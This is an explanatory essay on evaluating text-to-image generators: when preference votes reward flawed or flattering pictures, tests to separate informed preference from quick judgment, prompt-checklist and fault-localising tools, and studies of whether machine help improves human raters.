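Exaggeration alone doesn't make a picture an exploit. A picture of a sunset on a living room wall is mostly there for people to enjoy, and they may enjoy a brighter one more. But a passport photo has to look like its owner, and a flattering one that doesn't will fail at the border.

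People can also easily assume a supernormal effect where none exists. Researchers expected the begging calls of cuckoo chicks, which grow up in other birds' nests, to make barn swallows bring more food. *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* reports that swallow parents did not feed their young more often when researchers played them the calls, and that the males fed them less. Claims that saturated colour or large eyes exploit human instincts need the same kind of test.

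### Five tests

Each of the following tests asks people to choose between two pictures, changes one thing, and asks again.

| Test | What changes | What it would measure |
|---|---|---|
| Longer inspection | Raters can zoom in and take as long as they like | How much the choice depended on a first glance |
| Fault pointed out | Someone circles the fault | Whether raters mind the fault once they see it |
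| Purpose stated | The prompt includes what the picture is for | Whether the preferred picture suits its use |
| Repeated exposure | Raters live with the picture for several weeks | Whether the appeal outlasts the novelty |
| Many outputs together | Raters see the generator's pictures for dozens of prompts | Whether they still want this look when everything has it |

People change some of their answers for no particular reason, so each test needs a control group that votes twice with nothing changed:

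effect of the test = share who switch in the test group − share who switch in the control group

Suppose 40% of the raters who chose a picture with a malformed hand change their choice after someone circles the hand, and 12% of the control group change theirs anyway. The circle then accounts for 28 percentage points of the 40%.

Pueyo, a newsletter writer, initially liked an AI-generated image but changed his mind after inspecting it. It was one of many AI-generated entries in a $1,000 poster competition he held, and it showed a man and burning ships, after the story of Hernán Cortés destroying his fleet so that his men could only go forward. The palette and parchment edges impressed Pueyo at first, but he then noticed that the man was walking towards the ships, which reverses the point of the story. This is one judge's account, and he was choosing posters to sell as well as looking at the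 image for longer.

Pointing out a fault can change a vote for the wrong reason. In *Perceptions of AI-generated profile pictures* (2026), 817 American adults rated AI-generated profile pictures as higher in quality than professional photos of the same people. Telling participants that a picture was AI-generated lowered their ratings of its quality, even though it didn't point out any fault. Circling a malformed hand might also change votes partly by suggesting that the picture is bad. Researchers could check by circling a well-formed hand for another group and counting how many people change their votes.

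Repeated exposure creates a similar complication, because people often come to like something more just from having seen it before, an effect Robert Zajonc described in 1968. A preference that lasts for a month may therefore be partly a result of seeing the image repeatedly during that month. Time can also lower people's opinion of an image. Han van Meegeren's forged Vermeers fooled art experts in the twentieth century, but Sumner, in *School of Rembrandt, fake Vermeers, and AI art*, finds them inferior even to one of Vermeer's weakest paintings. Sumner knows which ones are fake, though, which may make the difference look more obvious than it is.

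### Where the tests disagree

No published study appears to have run all five tests on the same pictures. The table gives the results that seem most likely for four pictures that won a quick vote.

| Picture | Longer inspection | Fault pointed out | Purpose stated | Repeated exposure | Many outputs together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed hand | Often reverses | Usually reverses | Depends on the use | Probably reverses | Little effect |
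| Missing napkin | Survives unless raters reread the prompt | Depends on why the user asked for it | Reverses if the use requires it | Probably survives | Little effect |
| Over-bright sunset | Survives | Mostly survives | Reverses for a weather record | May fade | Probably reverses |
| Idealised face | Mostly survives | Mostly survives | Reverses if the user needs an ordinary face | Unclear | Probably reverses |

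The malformed hand is the clearest exploit, but even here two tests can give different results. Someone may study the picture for a minute without finding the extra finger and still prefer it, then change their mind when a friend mentions the finger. Another user may notice the finger but keep the picture because they think nobody will care about a background figure in a rough sketch. The generator hasn't exploited that user, because the choice was informed.

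Whether the missing napkin makes the image an exploit depends on who requested the picture. A café owner who wants to show off new napkins will reject it as soon as someone points out the omission, but a user who mentioned a napkin only to set the scene may not mind. Both might have cast the same vote in a quick comparison, so we can't tell them apart by their votes.

A bright orange sunset probably passes every test that looks at a single picture, unless the user needs an accurate record. Otherwise, the problem shows only when it sits beside forty other pictures with the same glow, and that problem is the generator's lack of range. If developers discounted votes for bright sunsets as errors, they would be correcting people who had made no mistake.

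Only the inspection and pointing-out tests can reveal a rater exploit. The stated-purpose test mainly measures whether a picture suits the user's needs, and the many-outputs test measures style collapse. A generator can fail both of these even when each rater, fully informed, would still prefer its picture to the other one on the screen.

### Faces that outscored professional models

The idealised face is the hardest of the four cases, because people's attraction to it is real and seems to last. Nautilus reports an experiment from April 2026 by the plastic surgeon Nitzan Kenig and colleagues, published as *Facial Beauty According to AI*. Three plastic surgeons rated the attractiveness of 50 generated female faces and of 50 real models in photographs. The generated faces averaged 7.8 out of 10 and the models 6.9. One of the generated faces, made with the prompt "young ugly female face", had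 flawless freckled skin, full lips and long lashes.

*Facial Beauty According to AI*, the software vendor OwnYourAI's summary of the study, gives more detail. The team made 80 images with Meta's Vibes, excluded nine and drew 50 at random from the rest. The photographs came from a model agency. Nobody told the surgeons that some faces were artificial. Two of them guessed that all the images were AI-generated, and the third guessed that 75% were.

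Ratings by three surgeons of pictures from one generator don't establish much about taste in general. The average of 7.8 covers all the generated faces, so it doesn't show how the "ugly" ones scored. But the surgeons rated beauty without reference to the prompts, so a face that was supposed to be ugly could accurately receive a high score and still fail the user who requested it. Such requests can also go wrong in another way. The 2025 study *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* found that prompts with supposedly ugly traits, such as a wide nose, consistently led to images that raters found more sexually explicit.

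*Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger comparison. The researchers asked generators for people such as a female lawyer or a male cook, without mentioning looks. 550 American adults then rated the attractiveness of a sample of the faces alongside photographs of real people. On a scale from 1 to 7, the photographs averaged 3.10. Faces from all 23 generators with enough rated images averaged higher, by 0.34 to 2.06 points. Most of the photographs showed ordinary people rather than models, which made it easier for the generated faces to score higher. Professional fashion models scored above the average generated face on two automated measures, the opposite of the surgeons' result, although these measures agreed only moderately with human ratings.

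Nautilus gives three possible explanations for such faces, and there is some evidence on each.

**Training data.** Alvero suggests that attractive people are more likely to appear in online photographs, because people upload flattering pictures and marketers photograph attractive people. Generators would then reproduce this bias. This probably explains part of the effect, but a generator can also produce faces more attractive than those in its training images. Alvero and colleagues found that faces from StyleGAN2, an older face generator, scored 0.45 standard deviations above its training photographs, a collection called FFHQ, on one automated measure of attractiveness and 0.39 above them on another.

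A generator learns what faces have in common, so its output may lack the unusual features of real individuals. *Training AI Models for Aesthetic Facial Evaluation* cites research on 1,550 faces from ten populations, in which people found faces less attractive the further their proportions were from the average. The same research found no robust effect of symmetry, which many people assume is important. Averaging would explain StyleGAN2's advantage over its training photographs, since that generator did not learn from preference votes. However, newer generators scored a further 0.86 and 0.52 standard deviations above StyleGAN2 on the two measures, so something else probably contributed. The comparison includes only 211 StyleGAN2 faces, and a third measure ranked them above the newer generators' faces.

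Mannering and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that training on human preferences makes generated faces more attractive. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2.1 and a small face generator on PickScore, and the predicted attractiveness of both models' faces rose during training. The earlier training data did not change, so preference training can raise attractiveness by itself. However, a model can generate unusually attractive faces without it. Stable Diffusion 1.5 dates from 2022, before most methods for training on preference scores, and in the audit by Alvero and colleagues its faces already scored more than a standard deviation above photographs on all three automated measures.

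All three explanations probably apply, but nobody has measured how much each contributes. They also overlap, because developers use aesthetic scorers trained on people's ratings to select training images. Alvero and colleagues say they can't attribute changes between releases to any one cause, because developers change the data, preference training, filters and architecture at the same time.

An attractive face can also harm people who had no part in choosing it, and none of the five tests would reveal that harm. Alvero and colleagues asked 570 adults to assess job applicants. Some participants saw twelve applicants with ordinary photographs mixed in with profiles whose AI-generated faces had been chosen for attractiveness. They advanced 72.5% of the twelve to an interview, compared with 77.4% among participants who saw only real, unretouched faces. They also rated the twelve 0.17 points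 lower on trustworthiness, on a 1-to-7 scale. The generated faces also differed from the real ones in polish and ethnic mix, so the experiment doesn't show which feature was responsible. It does show how a picture could fully satisfy its user, even after reflection, and still disadvantage someone else.

### A blind test of AI art

The dispute is sharper over art, since a painting has no prompt to satisfy and often no practical use. In 2024 the blogger Scott Alexander showed 50 pictures to about 11,000 people and asked which were by humans and which by AI. *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?* reports a median score of 60%, where guessing would give 50%. Participants also named their favourite picture, and six of the ten most popular, including the top two, were AI-generated. Among the 1,278 people who said they utterly loathed AI art, five of the top ten were AI-generated, again including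 the top two.

Alexander concludes that most people slightly preferred the AI art. The favourites are weak evidence for this, because 26 of the 50 pictures were AI-generated. Ten pictures drawn at random would include at least six AI images about 42% of the time, and the top two would both be AI images about a quarter of the time. Thousands of people voted, so the ranking of these pictures is reliable, but 50 pictures are too few to compare AI art with human art in general. The results do show that many people who dislike AI art can like individual examples when they don't know the source.

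In *People prefer A.I. art because people prefer bad art*, Read objects that Alexander skewed the test by choosing which images to include. Alexander left out AI images with garbled text, misshapen hands or the familiar DALL-E "house style", and human works with obvious signs of their origin. The test therefore compared the AI images that most resemble human art with the human art that most resembles AI images. Alexander acknowledges that this selection makes the test unrepresentative. Read also objects that participants saw small digital reproductions. Ingres's *The Apotheosis of Homer*, in the Louvre, is roughly 12 by 16 feet, and its size and surface are part of its effect. Lantz, in *Artt in the Age of Artifficial Intelligence*, agrees that the test measured reactions to image files without their context.

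Despite these objections, Read accepts that people liked the AI pictures, and argues that the pictures appealed to them because they are kitsch. Read sees the overall favourite, an Impressionist-style riverside café, as "art for a dentist's office", comforting and obvious compared with the tension in Van Gogh's *Café Terrace at Night*. Read compares this to an experiment by Brian Porter and Edouard Machery in which people preferred AI-generated poems to famous ones, partly because the AI poems were easier to follow. When explaining their guesses about authorship, participants said 144 times that a human poem didn't make sense, and only 29 times that an AI poem didn't.

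This is a claim about which pleasures are worth having. Alexander's post also includes a different kind of complaint, about faults that people have missed. A friend who makes digital art under the name Ilzo described one of Alexander's favourite AI pictures, of an ancient gateway, as full of details that stop making sense on inspection. Its ornaments don't resemble anything, even in a worn-down form, and arches on one column trail off halfway. Other people can check these observations and decide whether they still like the picture. Alexander doesn't say whether the critique changed his opinion. Professional artists scored 66% on the test, and those who also hated AI art scored 68%, so some critics may be reacting to details that other people overlook.

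Read's complaint would be harder to test. Someone could hang the café image and the Van Gogh in two rooms of a person's home for a year, then ask which the person would rather keep. If they still chose the café, Read could say that they had poor taste, but not that the generator had tricked them.

### The charge of paternalism

One objection to discounting votes is that it substitutes the developer's taste for other people's. A vote is evidence of what a real person picked, whereas an informed preference that nobody has tested is a guess about what an imaginary person would pick under conditions the developer chose. With enough freedom to choose those conditions, a developer could set aside almost any vote. People who prefer comforting pictures would then get fewer of them because someone better educated had decided they didn't really want them.

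Slower judgment is not always a better guide. If people will see a picture on a phone for two seconds, a two-second vote tests it under the right conditions, and a fault that takes a minute to find may never matter. Reflection can also distort judgment. People with time to think may choose what they believe a cultured person would choose, and Alexander suspects that some contempt for AI art is really deference to prestige.

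This objection is strong against predicted preferences, but much weaker against tests in which raters decide for themselves. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill describes a person about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time for a warning, a bystander may pull the person back, because the person doesn't want to fall into the river. If the danger is only a possibility, the bystander should give a warning and let the person decide. Circling a malformed hand gives a rater that kind of warning. It becomes paternalism if the rater looks at the hand and still prefers the picture, but the developer trains the model to avoid such pictures anyway.

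Training on pooled votes can also override what an individual user wants. Mannering and colleagues searched for starting noise that raises HPSv2.1 scores, extending the search to 50 steps for prompts asking for an attractive face, a face and an unattractive face. Predicted attractiveness rose for all three. According to an automatic classifier, 61 of the 300 faces also changed from male to female, and three changed from female to male. A user who wants an unattractive face, perhaps for a character in a novel, gets one shaped by the crowd's taste, much as the critic of paternalism fears that developers will impose theirs.

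A generator that adapts to each user can avoid many of these conflicts. In the earlier example, pooling the votes of fashion lovers and minimalists led to polished illustrations for everyone. If the generator learns which group a user belongs to, or lets them steer with reference pictures as Krea 2 does, both groups can get the style they prefer without anyone having to decide whose taste is better.

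Tuning a generator to one person's votes doesn't help with faults that person can't see. The generator could learn their blind spots along with their taste, so it would still need some way to show them what they had missed. Such tuning also doesn't help the applicants in the hiring experiment.

Developers must still choose a default for users who haven't expressed a taste, such as someone who types "a doctor" without describing the doctor's looks. Mannering and colleagues propose that a preference score should depend on attractiveness only when the prompt asks for it. That goes against what raters tend to pick, but a user who wants a good-looking doctor can get one by adding a word to the prompt.

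## Machine aids for checking the prompt and locating faults

Somebody has to find a fault, such as the missing napkin or a malformed hand, before anyone can point it out to a rater. Software can do some of that searching. Checklist tools compare a picture with its prompt one requirement at a time, so they can catch the missing napkin. Fault localisers look for defective parts of the picture, such as the hand, and mark them on the image.

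### Turning a prompt into questions

*TIFA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early checklist tool built from three models. GPT-3, a language model, takes the prompt without the picture and lists the things mentioned, including objects, colours, numbers and positions. It then generates two questions about each, such as "Are there three dogs?" and "How many dogs are there?" for the number in "a photo of three dogs". Another language model answers the questions from the prompt alone, and the tool drops any question for which the two models' answers differ. A vision-language model answers the remaining questions from the picture, and the score is the share of its answers that match the prompt.

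The checklist scores had a rank correlation of 0.60 with people's ratings of how well pictures matched their prompts, compared with 0.33 for CLIP. A checklist also shows which requirement a picture failed, whereas CLIP gives only one number for the whole picture.

Cho, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Davidsonian Scene Graph*, found several problems with checklists of this kind. Some questions asked two things at once. If the answer to "is there a blue motorcycle?" is no, the motorcycle might be missing or red. Other questions repeated each other, so one detail counted twice. The answers could also be inconsistent, as when a model answered no to whether there was a motorcycle and then yes to whether it was blue.

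One tool breaks the prompt into the smallest claims that can be true or false, writes one question for each, and records which questions depend on others. For example, if the image has no motorcycle, the tool skips the question about the motorcycle's colour. Experts checked the questions for 30 prompts and found that 97.5% were unique, compared with 65.4% for TIFA.

Ban and colleagues apply the same method to much longer prompts in Arena-T2I Hard. Gemini 3 Pro writes the questions, about 31 per prompt, and Gemini 3 Flash answers them. Long prompts are useful here because the leading generators now do well on short ones. The 11 closed generators scored 0.84 to 0.95 on the 2023 prompts from Cho and colleagues, but 0.52 to 0.86 on Arena-T2I Hard. The generators differed most on 21 prompts largely about lettering, where scores ran from 0.47 to 0.91.

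### A mandala without cassettes

In their paper on combining rewards, Ban and colleagues print the full checklist for a real request. The user wanted a colouring-book page showing a symmetrical mandala made of charms from a lullaby mobile (moons, tiny skulls, cassettes and keys). The page had to be in portrait format, 8.5 by 11 inches at 300 dots per inch, with a half-inch margin. The last column below gives the answers for an imaginary page missing only the cassettes.

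| No. | Question | Depends on | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is there a mandala? | – | yes |
| 2 | Is it symmetrical? | 1 | yes |
| 3 | Does it have repeating patterns? | 1 | yes |
| 4 | Are there moons? | – | yes |
| 5 | Are the moons part of the mandala? | 1, 4 | yes |
| 6 | Are there skulls? | – | yes |
| 7 | Are the skulls tiny? | 6 | yes |
| 8 | Are the skulls part of the mandala? | 1, 6 | yes |
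| 9 | Are there cassettes? | – | no |
| 10 | Are the cassettes part of the mandala? | 1, 9 | no, without being asked |
| 11 | Are there keys? | – | yes |
| 12 | Are the keys part of the mandala? | 1, 11 | yes |
| 13 | Do the elements look like lullaby mobile charms? | 1 | yes |
| 14 | Does it look like a colouring-book page? | – | yes |
| 15 | Is it in portrait orientation? | – | yes |
| 16 | Is there a visible margin? | – | yes |

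Question 10 fails automatically because question 9 did. The score is the share of questions with the answer "yes":

score = 14 / 16 = 0.875

If the tool ignored dependencies, the vision-language model might wrongly confirm that the absent cassettes were part of the mandala, and the page would score 15/16, or about 0.94.

Every question has the same weight, so the cost of a fault depends on how many questions it affects.

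| What is wrong with the page | Questions failed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The mandala is lopsided | 1 | 0.94 |
| There is no margin | 1 | 0.94 |
| There are no cassettes | 2 | 0.88 |
| There are no skulls | 3 | 0.81 |
| The charms are all there, but not arranged in a mandala | 8 | 0.50 |

The last row seems fair, since the mandala was the main point of the request. But a page loses more points for missing skulls than for missing cassettes only because the user called the skulls tiny. A lopsided mandala loses only one point, although someone who wanted a symmetrical one might throw the page away. Two pages with the same score can have different faults, so a list of failed questions is more useful to a rater than the total.

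The checklist also omits the page size and the 300 dots per inch, and it requires only a "visible" margin instead of a half-inch one, so a page with two-inch margins could get full marks. A vision-language model can't judge printed size by looking, but a simple program could check that the file measures 2,550 by 3,300 pixels. FLUX.2-dev made its pictures for this evaluation at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, so none of them could have met the request, whatever their scores. Ban and colleagues acknowledge that no human annotators checked the questions.

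### Wrong answers and how they spread

Ban and colleagues tested the models that answer the questions by comparing their answers with a person's on 1,810 questions about 100 generated pictures. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the person 93.0% of the time and Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, 91.9%. These figures are less impressive than they look, because the person answered "yes" 70% of the time, so a model that always answered "yes" would have reached 70% agreement.

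A better test of a checking tool is how many failures it catches. The two models answered "no" in 81% to 85% of the cases where the person did, so they passed roughly one failed requirement in six. An older model, Qwen3-VL-32B, caught 49% of failures, although its overall accuracy was only about five points lower. All 100 pictures came from Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, a fairly weak generator by 2026 standards. Newer generators may make mistakes that are harder to catch.

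One wrong answer can also cause the questions that depend on it to fail. One of the 100 prompts was for a picture of the Hindu god Vishnu with eight arms, sitting under a peepal tree, and its checklist had 33 questions. When Gemini 3 Flash received the questions one at a time, it answered that there was a peepal tree, that the leaves were green and that sunlight was filtering through. When it received all 33 together for the same picture, it answered that there was no peepal tree, so the questions about leaves and sunlight failed automatically. That one different answer lowered the picture's score by three points out of 33.

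Scores also depend on which model writes the questions. Ban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write new checklists for Arena-T2I Hard, with about 43 questions per prompt. Every generator's score fell, by 0.05 to 0.09, but none moved more than one place in the ranking. The two sets of questions agreed less well on individual prompts, where the correlation between their scores for the 11 generators averaged 0.67. A checklist can therefore rank generators reliably over hundreds of prompts and still be unreliable for judging which of two pictures is better, which is what a rater has to decide.

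### Counting, positions and lettering

Errors are more common on some kinds of question than others. Cho and colleagues compared the answers of PaLI, the best of their three vision-language models, with people's answers about pictures from three generators.

| What the question was about | Same answer as people |
|---|---|
| Colour | 84% |
| Whole objects | 83% |
| Spatial relations | 78% |
| Number of objects | 67% |
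| Lettering | 14% |

The 14% is far below what guessing would score on a yes/no question, because PaLI almost always answered "yes" if the picture contained any text, while people usually found that the text was wrong. Mistakes like this inflated the three generators' overall scores, which were 80% to 84% based on PaLI's answers and 59% to 66% based on people's.

These figures are from 2023, and the 2026 models are clearly better overall. But the 93% agreement for Gemini 3 Flash covers all kinds of question together, so its agreement on counting or spatial relations could be lower. The Vishnu picture suggests that both are still difficult for the models. The two Qwen models answered that the god had exactly eight arms, and Gemini answered that he did not. When given the questions separately, Gemini also answered that he had four arms on each side, which makes eight. On which hand held which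 object, Qwen3-VL-32B gave several "yes" answers where the person and the stronger models answered "no". This is only one picture, and a crowded one, but a rater would also find its arms tedious to count and might be tempted to trust the machine.

### Learning to mark faults

Even a perfect checklist would miss the café cup's loose handle, because the handle isn't in the prompt. Finding such a fault requires a tool that can detect when cups, hands and faces don't look as they should. These tools are usually trained on images in which people have marked the faults.

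Liang, He and colleagues (2023), in *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation*, collected annotations of about 18,000 pictures from Pick-a-Pic. Three annotators per picture clicked on anything implausible or inconsistent with the prompt, selected the words in the prompt that the picture didn't match, and rated the picture on four five-point scales. The researchers turned each click into a disc with a radius of one-twentieth of the picture's height, then averaged the annotators' discs into a heat map. In a picture 1,024 pixels high, each disc is about 100 pixels across, so one placed on a bad finger can cover an entire small hand.

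Only about 10% of the Pick-a-Pic pictures were free of artifacts and implausible details, so voters were mostly choosing between two flawed pictures.

The researchers then trained a network to predict the heat maps and ratings. Its heat maps for implausible regions had a correlation of 0.56 with people's, where 1 would be a perfect match. A much simpler image network, trained on the same marks, reached 0.51. Predictions of overall plausibility were better, with a correlation of 0.69.

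By comparison, PickScore's scores had a correlation of 0.01 with the plausibility ratings, although its training votes also came from Pick-a-Pic. Part of the reason may be that PickScore was trained to compare pictures made from the same prompt, and this test mixed prompts. But its scores had a correlation of 0.35 with ratings of how well pictures matched their prompts, and that test mixed prompts too. This is further evidence that a model trained on votes can learn very little about artifacts.

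Later tools also explain their marks. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ImageDoctor*, trained a vision-language model on the same collection to draw boxes around suspicious areas, write an analysis of them, and then produce ratings and heat maps. Training rewarded boxes that covered all the marked faults, included little else and didn't overlap. The model's ratings had an average correlation of 0.74 with people's, up from 0.59 for the best earlier model.

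Gemini 2.5 Flash, not people, wrote the explanations that ImageDoctor learned from. The researchers gave it the human marks and ratings and had it write reasoning to fit them, so a convincing explanation from ImageDoctor is weaker evidence of a fault than it may seem. The pictures were also old by the time of the study. Most of Pick-a-Pic came from versions of Stable Diffusion, so a high score on these pictures doesn't show that the tool works on newer generators.

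### When the annotators miss the fault

A localiser trained on human marks can learn to miss the faults that people miss. If three annotators each independently have a 30% chance of noticing a malformed hand, all three will miss it 34% of the time (0.7³), and the training data will record the hand as sound. If only one notices it, averaging the annotators' marks leaves the fault marked at a third of full strength.

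*Unveiling Perceptual Artifacts* (2026), a benchmark with 4,000 generated pictures from each of 13 generators, has annotators work in relay instead. Each one sees the previous annotators' marks and adds any faults they missed. The benchmark keeps all the marks, even conflicting ones, and three people then rate each mark as a clear artifact, ambiguous or no artifact. A fault that only one annotator finds therefore stays in the data at full size, with a separate record of how convincing others found it. However, a relay can't recover a fault that everyone misses, and annotators who see earlier marks may search the rest of the picture less carefully.

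### Missed faults and false alarms

General vision-language models can also look for faults without special training. In *SalArt-VQA*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested 20 of them on 475 generated pictures, each with one obvious fault that the researchers had selected. The models answered separate multiple-choice questions about whether there was a fault, which part of the picture it was in, which box contained it and which description fitted it. The test also included 356 real photographs, for which the right answer was that nothing was wrong.

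| Model | Faulty pictures flagged | Real photographs cleared | All four answers right on a faulty picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.4% | 50.3% | 53.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 86.3% | 68.3% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 83.4% | 93.3% | 32.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.6% | 100% | 11.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.6% | 100% | 1.9% |

Three human raters answered every question about the faulty pictures correctly, which shows how far behind the models were. But it also means the test covered only faults that people see easily when asked to look, so a tool that finds all of them might still miss faults that careful viewers overlook. The models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

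Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged almost every faulty picture, but also half of the real photographs. Its usefulness depends on how common faults are. In a batch of 1,000 generated pictures where 10% have an obvious fault, it would correctly flag about 99 and wrongly flag about 447, assuming it flags fault-free generated pictures as often as real photographs. Only 18% of its warnings would be right. Flash Lite would miss 17 of the 100 faulty pictures, but 58% of its warnings would be right. If 90% of the pictures were faulty, as in Pick-a-Pic, at least 94% of either model's warnings would be right.

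A model can correctly flag a picture as faulty but misidentify where the fault is. One picture shows a man holding a banana, with an extra finger on his left hand. Several models flagged the picture, but one cited the end of the banana and another the man's right hand, and none described the extra finger. Such mistakes matter for fine anatomy because a person who checks the right hand and finds nothing wrong may dismiss the warning and miss the extra finger.

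Some models also report faults that are not there. The researchers had made 119 of the faulty pictures by repainting one part of the body in a generated picture. They also showed the models the originals and asked where "a clearly visible artifact" was, if there was one, with "none" as an option. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose a nonexistent fault at least once for every original. Claude Opus 4.6 did so for 99% of them, although it had correctly rejected such suggestions for 96% of the real photographs. It may have detected that the pictures were generated and answered as if they must contain a fault.

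In another check, the researchers asked the models to describe the fault but supplied no picture. GPT-5.4 always chose the option stating that no image was provided. Claude Opus 4.6 picked one of the other answers 68% of the time.

### Newer generators

Specialised localisers also did poorly on these pictures. Zhang and colleagues tested three, LEGION, PAL4VST and SIDA, taking as each tool's answer whichever of four boxes overlapped most with the areas it marked. LEGION picked the right box for fewer than half of the faulty pictures, and the other two were close to the 25% expected from guessing. The tools also had no way to indicate that a picture was sound.

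Many of the pictures came from Imagen 4, Midjourney and FLUX.2 klein, and FLUX.2 klein is newer than all three localisers. Some of the failures may therefore be due to unfamiliar generators, but the researchers did not run the same test on older pictures. Turning a detailed mask into a choice of box may also have reduced the tools' accuracy.

Many published accuracy figures don't show whether a detector works beyond the benchmark it was tested on. A tool that does well on a single benchmark may have learned patterns specific to that benchmark's generators or annotators. *ArtifactLens* (2026) tests its detector on five existing benchmarks of faults in human figures, and reports that no earlier work had used more than one. It adapts vision-language models using only hundreds of labelled pictures. If that is enough, developers could label a fresh set whenever a new generator appears, instead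 of relying on labels from 2023.

### Finding the moment in a video

In a video, a tool has to find when a fault happens as well as where. *BrokenVideos* (2025) provides training data for this, with 3,091 faulty clips in which people marked the affected regions by hand. It adds 748 clean clips so that localisers also learn what a sound video looks like. A separate set of 150 faulty and 150 clean clips serves as a test. One of its measures is region similarity:

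region similarity = area marked by both the tool and the person / area marked by either

If a faulty thumb covers 400 pixels and the tool marks 600, of which 300 are on the thumb, the similarity is 300 / 700 = 0.43. The marking would be too imprecise for repainting the thumb automatically, but probably good enough to show a person where to look.

False alarms are a bigger problem in video because there are so many frames. In the earlier example, a cup handle passes through someone's thumb for six frames. A five-second clip at 24 frames per second has 120 frames, so the other 114 are sound. A tool that wrongly flags 5% of sound frames will flag about six of them, roughly as many as there are faulty frames. Requiring several flagged frames in a row would remove many isolated false alarms, but it could also miss a fault that lasts only one or two frames.

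General vision-language models can get the timing wrong too, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did with the melting ice. Researchers could use the fault times in *Physion-Eval* to test directly how accurately a tool times a fault.

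## Whether raters judge better with machine help

A tool that finds a fault in a picture, such as a loose cup handle, improves a rater's vote only if the rater looks where the tool points, recognises the fault and cares enough to choose differently. The tool's accuracy therefore doesn't show whether it helps. To find out, researchers would have to compare the rater alone, the tool alone, and the rater with the tool on the same pictures. They would have to score all three against careful inspection, because other people's quick votes contain the errors that the tool should correct.

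Careful inspection can be demanding. For *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2026), 15 experts annotated generated images on 4K monitors in a laboratory. Each handled at most 30 images a day, and at least three other experts reviewed every annotation.

Published experiments that compare preference votes made with and without machine help are hard to find, although assisted annotation is already in use. In *ImagenWorld* (2026), a vision-language model listed possible faults in each picture, and 22 annotators ticked the ones they agreed with or added others by hand. Only a comparison with annotators who had no list could show whether the list improved their judgments.

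### Warnings about fake videos

The closest controlled evidence comes from studies of deepfakes, which are videos manipulated with a neural network, often to change a face. Viewers judge whether a video is real, so their answers can be right or wrong, unlike a choice between two café pictures.

*Deepfake Caricatures* (Fosco, Josephs and colleagues, 2022) tested two kinds of warning on 50 difficult deepfakes mixed with 50 real videos. One was a text label. The other exaggerated movement wherever a network predicted that people would see artifacts, which made the fake faces ripple and warp. Viewers without help caught 53% of the fakes, compared with 78% for those who saw text labels and 94% for those who saw the distorted versions. In a second experiment, the distortion raised detection by 14 percentage points after 300 milliseconds of viewing and by 43 points after five seconds.

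In *Effects of Browsing Conditions and Visual Alert Design on Human Susceptibility*, Josephs, Fosco and Oliva used the same distortion and raised detection of fake videos from 73% to 95%. When a fifth of the videos were fake instead of half, unaided viewers caught 55% of the fakes, mainly because they had become more reluctant to answer "fake", while viewers of the distorted versions still caught 95%. Raters may likewise miss a larger share of faults as generators improve and make fewer of them.

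These gains are a best case because the researchers gave warnings only for videos they knew were fake. Viewers could also score well by learning that rippling faces meant a video was fake, without ever seeing the original fault.

Real detectors make mistakes, and people often ignore a detector even when it is right. Josephs and colleagues cite a study in which people working with a 90% accurate model reached only 63% accuracy. They also cite *Deepfake detection by human crowds, machines, and machine-informed crowds* (Groh, Epstein and colleagues, 2021), in which participants changed their minds only 12% of the time after seeing a model's prediction. That study had 15,016 participants. The people and the model were about equally accurate but made different kinds of mistakes. People who saw the model's predictions did better than either alone, though wrong predictions often made them less accurate.

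A warning that doesn't say where to look is much less useful. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, 78.4% of participants failed to single out the fake among five videos, even though they were told that at least one was a deepfake. Of those who picked just one video, 60.7% chose a genuine one. General advice may not help either. *Unmasking Illusions* (2024) found that telling people about typical artifacts did not make them significantly better at detecting deepfakes, though it seemed to make them more confident.

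### When a person and a machine beat the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The differences below are in standard deviations, and a positive number means humans and AI together did better.

| Human with AI, compared with | Difference |
|---|---|
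| the human alone | +0.64 |
| the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| the better of the two, when choosing among options | −0.27 |
| the better of the two, when creating something | +0.19 |
| the better of the two, when that was the human | +0.46 |
| the better of the two, when that was the AI | −0.54 |

The gain for creative tasks was small enough that it could have been chance, and it may not apply to raters, who choose between pictures rather than create them. People usually did better with AI help than without it, but when the AI was the better judge, adding a person tended to make the result worse.

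In one of the experiments, people detected fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with an AI's help, but the AI alone reached 73%. When identifying birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, which again scored 73% by itself. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the machine.

Studies of text and code found similar benefits. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) found that model-written critiques helped people notice more flaws in summaries. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) found that models caught more bugs in code than paid human reviewers did. People working with the models caught about as many bugs as the models alone, but reported fewer that didn't exist.

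Either the human or the machine may be the better judge of images and videos. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) states its main result in its title, but it also found that the models' confidence was less well calibrated than people's. *Is this real?* found that an algorithm beat people at detecting fake face images, but people beat a different algorithm at detecting fake videos. Untrained viewers in *Physion-Eval* were better than vision-language models at recognising physically unrealistic clips.

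If these results carry over, developers should use the machine alone on questions it answers better than people do, and give people its help on the others. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that divided the work in advance, and the average gain of 0.22 in those experiments could be due to chance. Votes on taste should record what people like, so a machine alone can't replace human raters there, however well it finds faults.

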